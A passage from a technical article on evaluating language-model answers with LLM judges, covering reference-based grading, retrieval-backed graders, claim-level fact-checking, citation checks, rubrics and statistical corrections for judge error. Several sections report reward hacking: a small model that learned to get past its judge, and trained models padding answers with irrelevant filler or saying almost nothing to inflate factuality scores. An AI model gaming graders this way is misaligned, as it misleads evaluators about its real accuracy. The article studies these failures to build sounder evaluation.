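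The two scores that need a reference fell by 12 to 13 points, while the two that a grader can give from the response alone hardly changed. A grader that didn't have the reference could therefore easily have missed the decline.

A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with the first on 97.6%, which suggests that the comparison step is reliable. But both judges used the same references, so their agreement is not evidence that the references were correct.

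Even with a reference, a judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama 3 70B, as the judge, accepted responses consisting only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought Process:", 80.6% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time and o1 6.0%. A program can prevent most of these errors by rejecting any response without a final answer before it reaches the judge.

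### When the judge overrides the reference

A judge's own answer to a question can conflict with the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts by taking questions from four collections and replacing each reference with a wrong one. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an actor. The judge's instructions were to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted "Bing Russell" and rejected "Shere Khan".

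Thirteen judges took the test. These are results for four of them on SciQ, a set of school science questions, with references swapped at random for others of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted when the answer matched the swapped reference | Accepted when the answer contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
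| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The Llama and Qwen judges scored below the 50% that guessing would achieve because they often accepted the answer they would have given themselves and rejected the one that matched the reference. GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers.

The judges' beliefs seem to cause the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues chose as the replacement an answer that a judge itself had given, the drop almost disappeared. It was also larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, which a judge is probably less sure about.

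Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only partly, reducing its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2, and in the 50 cases the team read, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to override the reference. Larger models were not reliably better. However, GPT-5 was barely affected, and the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length mostly did better than those that don't.

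Random swaps exaggerate the problem, since few real references are as implausible as a randomly chosen answer. When the replacements were plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o dropped 22 points on SciQ and GPT-5 dropped about 1. A judge that ignores a wrong reference may also help the user. The danger is that it rejects a correct one, perhaps because the fact changed after the judge was trained or because a company's rules differ from common practice.

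Krumdick and colleagues' judges had the opposite fault and mostly followed wrong references. Their questions involved new calculations in finance, for which a judge would have had no firm prior answer, whereas SciQ covers facts that appear many times in every model's training data. Judges can't be relied on to catch errors in the references, or to follow a correct reference that contradicts a firm prior answer. A particular judge can be tested by swapping the references for a hundred or so questions and counting the verdicts that don't change.

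### FactForm

Reference lists for factual questions are often incomplete or out of date, so a judge given only the list will reject correct answers missing from it. Feng and colleagues built the grader FactForm for such cases. While developing it, they found that a judge with the references had wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66. An answer that matches the list is therefore probably right, but one that doesn't needs more investigation.

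FactForm works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question, without the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of the most relevant passages.
2. A second call to the model condenses the passages into a short factual note, or records that they don't settle the question.
3. The judge gets this note together with the question, the references and the model's answer. It then completes a form that has a fixed set of options for each entry.
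4. A program converts the completed form into a score.

Keeping the answer out of the first two steps prevents a persuasive wrong answer from steering the search towards pages that seem to support it. It also means that one note serves for every model's answer to the same question, which saves money. The scores are as follows:

| What the judge records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, with no choice between them | 0.25 |
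| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| A different answer, note silent, judge believes it correct / is unsure / believes it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

If the answer also says something false about the very thing the question asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. Call the result *B*. The judge separately estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

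*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*.

Suppose the reference list names a former champion, the answer names the current one, and the note supports the answer. Then *B* is 1, and if *h* is 0.95, the final score is 0.995. A judge with only the list would probably have given the answer 0.

The team fixed the design and the success criteria before testing FactForm on 998 new answers from five systems. People labelled 400 of these by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. Balanced error is the average of two numbers, namely the mean score that wrong answers received and the mean amount by which correct answers fell short of 1:

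| Grader | Mean score of wrong answers | Mean shortfall of correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Judge with references, right-or-wrong verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error of the nine graders tested, but it gave wrong answers more credit than the strict judge did, so which grader is better depends on the share of answers that are right. If that share is *a*, the average error per answer is 0.082*a* + 0.073(1 − *a*) for FactForm and 0.198*a* + 0.027(1 − *a*) for the strict judge. These are equal when *a* is about 0.28, so the strict judge would make smaller errors on average on a test where models get fewer than 28% of the questions right. It may also be safer as a training reward, because a model can learn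 to exploit a grader that accepts wrong answers.

FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers that the dataset's labels, which follow the references, marked as wrong. Roughly 30% of those answers were factually correct. On the answers marked wrong, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, while the judges with references had errors between 0.316 and 0.346. On answers marked as right, the strict judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. Someone with complete and current references has little reason to pay for FactForm, which cost about $3.40 per thousand answers, compared with $0.80 for a judge with references.

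Adding the notes to the ordinary judges' prompts, without the form, lowered balanced error by 0.017 to 0.019, about half the difference between the strict judge and FactForm. A developer who already has a judge could try this first.

The result also depends on the judge model. FactForm had a lower balanced error than the other graders in the main test, which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but not when GPT-6.1 Terra was the judge. All the questions were short, factual and in English, and Wikipedia was the only source. For 212 of the 998 questions, the passages didn't settle the answer. A loosely worded note can also support a wrong answer, so it is worth reading a sample before relying on the notes.

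### Having the judge answer first

Sometimes nobody has a reference and retrieval won't supply one, as with a newly written mathematics problem. Zhou found that a judge can do much better in such cases if it has to commit to its own answer before grading.

The test used wrong answers from the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to get past its own judge. When one prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if in doubt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A second prompt made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and accept only if they matched. That cut the false positive rate to 1.2%. In a third version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Its false positive rate on the full test set was also about 1%, and it accepted 97% of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly.

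The judge's answer acts as a reference that nobody has checked, and this sets a limit on the method. Let *T* be the true answer, *A* the model's answer and *S* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only when *S* = *A*. If the model is wrong, then *A* ≠ *T*, and a judge that accepts must have *S* ≠ *T* too. Therefore

FPR = P(*S* = *A* | *A* ≠ *T*) ≤ P(*S* ≠ *T* | *A* ≠ *T*).

The false positive rate cannot exceed the judge's error rate on the questions the model got wrong. The true positive rate equals the judge's accuracy on the questions the model got right.

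Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit on its FPR is about 7%. The measured FPR was lower because a false positive also requires two wrong answers to match, and wrong numbers rarely do. On a multiple-choice test with four options, two wrong answers would match about a third of the time by chance, so the FPR would be closer to the limit.

The limit assumes that the judge errs no more often than it would working alone, but a judge that can see the model's answer might copy its mistake. Zhou uses the limit to test for this. The first prompt's FPR of 71.9% was about ten times what an independent solver could produce, so the judge must have relied on the answer it was grading or, possibly, never solved the problems at all, despite its instructions.

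It is important to measure the judge's error rate on the questions that the model gets wrong, which tend to be the harder ones. A judge might solve 90% of a test but only half of those questions, and the limit would then be 50% rather than 10%. Zhou's experiment is close to the best case. The model under test answered with its reasoning turned off and got about 20% right, so a judge that could solve 93% was far stronger at math, even though it was the same model. A judge and a model of similar ability would share many more mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues saw this problem when GPT-4o graded against its own solutions and agreed with the experts less often on questions it couldn't solve.

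Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as the model under test, the judge that answered first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

Zhou's best-of-16 programming test shows what happens when the judge is weaker. The gap is again the judge's pass rate minus the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests:

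| Judge | Gap with ordinary judging | Gap when the judge writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

Two correct programs can look completely different, so a script can't simply check whether they match, as it can with numbers. The small judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and writing them before grading made its grading worse. The larger judge improved but still overstated success by more than 20 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

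Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the reward in training on mathematics problems. The method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit, but the model's accuracy did not improve. Anyone who adopts the method for training should still keep a hidden check.

### Comparing the designs

The costs below leave out the references themselves, which are often the largest expense.

| Design | Usual direction of error | Cost | Suitable tasks |
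|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects correct answers in other words | Almost nothing | Multiple choice, answers in a fixed format |
| Rule-based checker | Rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation | Almost nothing to run, some time to configure | Numbers and formulas |
| Rules, then a judge for the rejections | Accepts whatever wrong answers the judge accepts | A judge call for each rejected answer | Mathematics and science with varied notation |
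| Unit tests | Accept programs with faults they don't exercise | Writing the tests and running the code | Programming |
| Proof checker | Accepts valid proofs of the wrong statement | Formalising each problem and reviewing the statement | Formal mathematics |
| LLM judge with a reference | Rejects correct answers missing from the reference, and may overrule a reference it disbelieves | About $0.80 per thousand short answers | Facts and worked problems that people can phrase in many ways |
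| FactForm | Gives wrong answers more credit than a strict judge does | About $3.40 per thousand short answers | Factual questions with incomplete or outdated references |
| Judge that answers first | Accepts mistakes it shares with the model, and rejects correct answers it can't reach itself | One full solution per question | Problems without a reference that the judge can reliably solve |

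## Grading tasks that have many acceptable answers

Those designs depend on a question having one right answer. A request for a summary of a news article, medical advice or a legal opinion has no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same article may have little in common, so a grader that compares one with the other can easily count a different choice of facts as an error.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much harm this does, using the news summaries where giving their judge the article had made it flag fewer correct sentences. Each article also came with a human-written reference summary, so they could test how well the judge found wrong sentences when given the article, the reference, both or neither. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that people had labelled as wrong.

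| Judge receives the summary and | Precision | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.544 | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 0.535 | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 0.739 | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.579 | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding a correct reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain (82%). With the reference, the judge found 93% of the wrong sentences instead of 84%, but only because it flagged far more sentences of every kind.

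Suppose an article about a flood mentions a collapsed bridge, two deaths and an evacuated school, and the reference summary leaves out the school. If another summary includes the school, the judge marks that sentence as unsupported because the reference doesn't mention it, although the sentence should be checked against the article, which does. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a whole article, but they did not test this explanation.

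Questions with a single answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference answer nor the supporting facts, 0.852 with the facts, and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the facts raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct short answer repeats it. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the judge caught only slightly more with the reference (88%) than with the facts (85%).

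Both results held up when Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs. The result on summaries comes from one judge and one collection, so the loss could be smaller elsewhere. Still, it makes sense to give a judge the reference only when it is the one acceptable answer. For a summary, the judge should get the source and no reference. Evaluators can still use the reference to list facts that every acceptable answer needs.

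### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be mostly right, so a single verdict on it conveys little. The usual alternative is to split it up:

1. Break the answer into claims that can each be true or false alone, replacing "it" and "she" with names.
2. Set aside opinions and other statements that nobody could check, and mark claims that don't bear on the question.
3. For each remaining claim, find the relevant passage in the source and record whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Require the judge to quote or number the passage.
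4. Report the number of claims and the share that the source supports.

Here is an invented summary of a town council's minutes: "On 14 March the council approved a new central library by seven votes to two. The $12 million building will open in 2028 and will be the largest library in the county."

| Claim | In the minutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the library on 14 March | Same date | Supported |
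| The vote was seven to two | Same count | Supported |
| The building will cost $12 million | Same figure | Supported |
| It will open in 2028 | Work starts in 2028, opening planned for 2030 | Contradicted |
| It will be the largest library in the county | No mention | Not found |

The summary reads well, but the minutes support only three of its five claims. The last claim could be true, but it counts as an error because the summary was supposed to report only what was in the minutes. A grader checking an answer to an open question, by contrast, should look for other evidence.

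FActScore (2023) popularised this method by checking biographies one fact at a time. SAFE (2024) extended it to other subjects with a web search for each claim. Newer methods mostly change how the text is divided. ElementCheck (2026) checks the elements of each verifiable sentence, and CREDENCE (2026) sets formal limits on splitting, because splitting too finely can make fact-checking worse. If the last claim were split into "it is a library", "it is in the county" and "it is the largest", the first two would pass easily and raise the score from 60% to 71%.

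A model can also raise the score by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Five correct facts about the council's history would bring the example to eight supported claims out of ten. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found such filler in roughly two fifths of long answers. They tested five methods of training models to be more factual and scored the answers with VeriScore, a 2024 metric that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against search results. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. In one of the five methods, the training reward rose with the amount of filler.

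Saying almost nothing also raises the share. One of the trained models gave biographies with an average of 0.6 claims, and it had the highest share of supported claims of the six models compared. To prevent this, the usual formula adds a measure of completeness. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, and a full answer needs about *K* supported claims, then

P = *S* / *T*, R = min(1, *S* / *K*), F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

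With *K* = 5, the library summary scores 0.60. A summary with only the first claim scores 0.33, although that claim is right. The padded version scores 0.89, so the formula penalises short answers but rewards filler even more, which makes the relevance check in step 2 essential.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the differences between models. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. In a human audit of 300 claims, it was right on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting cases where both annotators agreed. A low score may therefore partly reflect a poor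 search.

Splitting answers into claims is less of a worry, though it adds noise. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that a manual check of 410 automatically extracted claims found only one that misrepresented the answer. But two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of Amatya and colleagues' responses. Scoring the same answers twice shows how large a difference between models must be to exceed this noise.

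Rejecting every answer in which a checker finds an unsupported claim will also reject many flawless answers, because the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 85% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, close to the rates of Kumar and colleagues' judges when they had the document. If its errors are independent, the library summary passes only 0.85³ × 0.3² = 5.5% of the time, but a flawless summary with five claims passes only 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time. A less strict score is the share of claims accepted, which averages 63% for the library summary and 85% for the flawless one. That gap is large enough to rank models over many answers.

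A simple improvement is to number the source's sentences and require the judge to cite one for every complaint. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, this cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

### Opening the cited pages

In an answer with citations, each cited page is the source for a particular sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked citations in three steps. A program tested whether the link worked. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the right subject and, separately, whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

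The third step, checking whether the cited page supports the sentence, matters most. In reports by GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the sentence citing them. The best of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%. When GPT-5.4 could make 150 tool calls instead of 2, its rate of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17%, while working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Newer models now exist, but any pipeline that stops after the second step would miss the same decline.

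Some of those failures may be unfair. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, but the model may not have used citations that way. Their judge also gave a sentence no credit when the evidence was uncertain.

The instructions for this kind of judge need to be strict. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the judge splits a sentence into its factual parts, keeps every date, number and qualifier, and gives no credit when a source merely covers the same topic. *CompareDR* (2026) asks for separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. A second source can therefore confirm the claim without changing the verdict on the citation. A page that failed to load counts as missing evidence rather than a contradiction.

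*Wyvern* (2026) gives two standard summary measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited pages, taken together, support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a claim. A citation counts if its page is sufficient alone or if the other cited pages are sufficient only with it. Suppose a sentence states the year and city in which a company began and cites three pages. If one page gives the year, another gives the city and the third mentions only the founder, the sentence is fully supported, but only two of its three citations count toward precision.

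Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, show why graders should check an answer's accuracy separately from its citations. They collected Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, for 3,611 health questions. After correcting for their classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages gave. Across the questions, how well the cited pages supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy, as measured by doctors' criteria. A model can faithfully repeat a bad page, or give correct advice and attach the wrong link. Citation checks are still valuable for measuring whether a reader can verify an answer.

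### Rubrics with items that require a fact

The doctors' criteria came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with items worth between −10 and 10 points. One item adds 7 points if the answer "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another subtracts 8 points if the answer recommends taking a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after missing a dose. An LLM judge decides which items the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the maximum possible.

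A rubric allows for many answers because it lists only what a good answer must contain or avoid. The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

But a rubric can also reward fluency if its items are vague. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a check for items that a weak, evasive answer could pass. One of its examples is "Does not fabricate data", which an answer with no data meets automatically. In this table, the items on the right require specific content:

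| Fluent text can satisfy it | It requires a fact |
|---|---|
| Explains when antibiotics are appropriate | States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections |
| Does not fabricate data | Calculates the result from the figures in the question |
| Describes a sound method for spreading the lease cost | Gives this year's expense as $7,875 |

Rubricon keeps negative items where safety requires them, as in the warfarin example. For other items, the writer can ask whether someone who didn't know the answer could still meet the item. A more reliable test is to write a polished answer with the key facts wrong and see how many points it earns. *Autorubric* (2026) includes test answers of this kind, along with correct answers in a robotic style, which should keep their points for accuracy.

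The judge also needs more verdicts than "met" and "not met". The rubric in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) distinguishes an answer that leaves out a required fact from one that contradicts it. If an item requires the answer to name the plant *Daviesia longifolia*, naming a different plant is a contradiction, and most readers would consider that worse than naming no plant.

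In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to align LLM judges with human graders. However, a rubric drawn from one sample solution can reject other acceptable answers, just as a single reference can. German examination law forbids graders from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, or penalizing an error again in the steps that follow from it. Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on either rule.

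### Submitting answers whose score is known

Those tests are easy to set up because nobody has to grade answers by hand. The evaluator submits control answers whose correct score is obvious and checks for unexpected scores.

*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this with 81 practice cases for the German state law examination. A model receives the facts of a case and writes a full legal opinion. Three LLM judges compare the opinion with a reference solution, which averages about 7,000 words, and the final score is the median of their scores. For each case, the team also submitted the first three answers in this table, and the last two are worth adding.

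| Control answer | Proper score | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Full marks | The judge can't handle the length, or the instructions demand something the reference lacks |
| The reference solution to another case | Zero | The judge rewards expert style and structure |
| The facts of the case, restated | Zero | The judge rewards relevant vocabulary |
| A correct solution by a different route | Near full marks | The judge only matches the reference |
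| The reference with its main conclusion reversed | Clearly reduced | The judge doesn't follow the argument |

The second control is the best test for fluency because it is expert legal prose, with the right structure and plenty of statutes, that answers the wrong question. This control and the restated facts scored 0 on every case, while the reference solutions all scored 100.

That result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, as Al Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge. The judges had the reference in front of them, so they needed no legal knowledge to spot a solution to another case. The 32 models tested scored between 4.8 and 76.4, and the controls don't show whether a 60 is better than a 45. When Claude Opus 5 graded 21 of the essays as a check, it ranked them in much the same order as the panel but gave the better ones lower marks than the panel had. Its comments suggest that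 the panel was too lenient on invented statutes and reversed conclusions. Nobody has graded the essays by hand, so we can't be certain which is right, but an invented statute is a serious error in a legal opinion. The last control in the table would help to detect this kind of leniency.

### When experts disagree

Unlike a control answer, a real answer may not have an obvious score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 LLM judges grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Everyone had the official grading rules and a model answer. The three examiners gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

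One answer reached the right conclusion but did not cite section 1023/1, which the model answer treats as decisive. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The rules don't specify which score applies when a decisive citation is missing. Three LLM judges that the team studied more closely all noticed the omission and gave the answer 5.5 or 6. The disagreement was therefore about how many points to deduct for the omission, which further evidence about the law could not settle.

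Three of the 15 answers had this problem. On these, 22 of the 26 LLM judges scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Anyone who picks a judge for its agreement with the average examiner will adopt the majority's reading, perhaps without noticing the other one. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three LLM judges did (0.73 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of the apparent noise in grading could come from a gap in the rules.

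Whoever is responsible for the rubric can fix such a gap by adding a rule that states how many marks to deduct for an omitted citation. The experts then regrade the affected answers. If both readings are legitimate, the evaluator can report scores under each. Averaging the examiners' marks of 1, 7 and 8 would give 5.3, which none of them would defend.

Experts differ even when the rules cover the case, so one person's marks are a weak standard. Nagl cites a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks were 6.47 points apart on average. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, one professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the group's mean. A few answers graded by many experts are therefore better for validating an automated judge than many answers graded by one.

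Evaluators should then compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Agnoli and colleagues did this on 3,000 HealthBench decisions and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed among themselves (0.707 against 0.681, averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). That makes it about as good a stand-in as another physician, but neither figure is high, and matching physicians who disagree with each other doesn't prove that the judge is right.

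It also helps to have each expert unknowingly grade a few answers twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts unexplained. No physician saw the same case twice, so nobody could tell whether the cause was carelessness, which calls for more graders, or a lasting difference in standards, which a clearer rule can fix.

### What to leave to preference

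Some differences between acceptable answers are purely matters of taste. Two summaries can both contain the necessary facts and no false ones, yet differ in whether they use a list or a paragraph, a warm or dry tone, or more or fewer examples. Votes from the intended readers can decide between them, as can an LLM judge that predicts those votes well.

The vote should come after the factual check and include only answers that passed it. The pipeline should report the two results separately, so that a friendlier tone can't offset a fall in accuracy.

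The factual check should include an answer's confidence, which may look like part of its tone but changes what it claims. The evidence may support "this rash is probably harmless" but not "this rash is harmless", even though readers may well prefer the more confident version.

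## Correcting a judge's scores with a small checked sample

Experts are slow and expensive, so an evaluator with thousands of answers to grade may be able to verify only 200 of them. An LLM judge can grade the rest, and the 200 checked answers show how far off its scores are. The evaluator can then correct the overall score and give it a valid margin of error, but this doesn't make the judge's verdict on any single answer more reliable.

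### Working backwards from the error rates

The oldest correction of this kind comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the pass-rate formula, which can also take the form

pass rate = FPR + accuracy × (TPR − FPR).

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

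In the first worked example, Model A had a pass rate of 0.675, and the judge had an FPR of 0.40 and a TPR of 0.95. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.675 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.50, which is the model's true accuracy.

Dividing by 0.55 also magnifies random error, multiplying the variance of the pass rate by 1 / 0.55², or about 3.3. With 2,000 judged answers, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 1 percentage point for the pass rate and about 1.9 points for the corrected accuracy.

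That figure treats the two error rates as known, but they come from checked answers and are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *p* is the pass rate on *n* judged answers, *a* is the corrected accuracy, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the checked sample. With 100 of each, the standard error for Model A rises to 5.2 points. Using 200 randomly chosen labels without the judge would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so in this case the judge makes the estimate less precise.

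Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than using the same number of labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it needs an accuracy of about 85% for the correction to match the labels alone, and then only for a model that is right half the time. At 90%, the correction is better for models with an accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval.

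Most of the uncertainty about Model A comes from the false positive rate. Checking 138 wrong answers and 62 right ones, instead of 100 of each, would lower the standard error from 5.2 to 4.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten of each kind first and using the results to divide the rest of the budget.

Very small samples can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Three labels could just as easily have produced a wrong but believable rate, which would have been harder to notice.

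A bootstrap can show how much the error rates contribute to the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeats the whole correction 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the data and new random values for both error rates. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### Correcting for the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method, avoids the division. It takes the judge's average verdict on all the answers and adds the average of the true label minus the judge's verdict on the checked answers. The true label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.

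Suppose a judge accepts 72% of 5,000 answers, and experts check another 200 drawn at random from the same pool:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 104 | 4 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 52 |

The judge wrongly accepted 20% of the checked answers and wrongly rejected 2%, so the average difference is 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.18. The corrected accuracy is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54.

The variance has two parts. The judge's average contributes 0.72 × 0.28 / 5,000, or about 0.00004. The difference is −1 for 20% of the checked answers, 1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.1876. Dividing that by 200 gives the second part, about 0.00094. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.031. Nearly all of the variance comes from the 200 checked answers, so having the judge grade another 50,000 answers would hardly reduce the error.

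A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = truth on checked answers + λ × (judge on all answers − judge on checked answers),

where each term is an average. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.63.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Number of labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
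| Raw judge score | 0.72 | 0.006 | – |
| 200 labels alone | 0.54 | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.54 | 0.050 | 99 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.54 | 0.031 | 254 |
| Tuned version | 0.54 | 0.029 | 299 |

The raw score has by far the smallest standard error, but it is 18 points too high. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The tuned version is also more reliable when the judge is poor. If the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels, while Rogan–Gladen divides by a number close to zero.

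These guarantees weaken when there are few labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that the standard test could report too many false differences in small samples, partly because the estimates of λ and the variance were noisy. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each model, and Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15.

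Even a judge that agrees well with people can need correction, though developers sometimes skip it because agreement is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and ran ordinary significance tests on the raw judge scores. For ratings on a scale, false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with real translations, where the 95% intervals from one uncorrected LLM metric contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

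### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, the tuned method made 200 labels worth about 300. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited judged answers, it multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

The judge accepted 52% of all the checked answers correctly, so

ρ² = (0.52 − 0.54 × 0.72)² / (0.54 × 0.46 × 0.72 × 0.28) = 0.34,

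and the factor is about 1.5. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better when the verdicts are simply right or wrong and the labels come from a random sample.

Their main result applies to new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels, however many answers it grades. Intuitively, such a judge agrees with the truth no more often than a program that accepts every answer.

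The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge agrees with the truth 78% of the time and the model is right only 54%. Dorner and colleagues also give a looser limit, a factor of about 4 here, for judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. The judge's actual correlation still limits the gain to a factor of 1.5.

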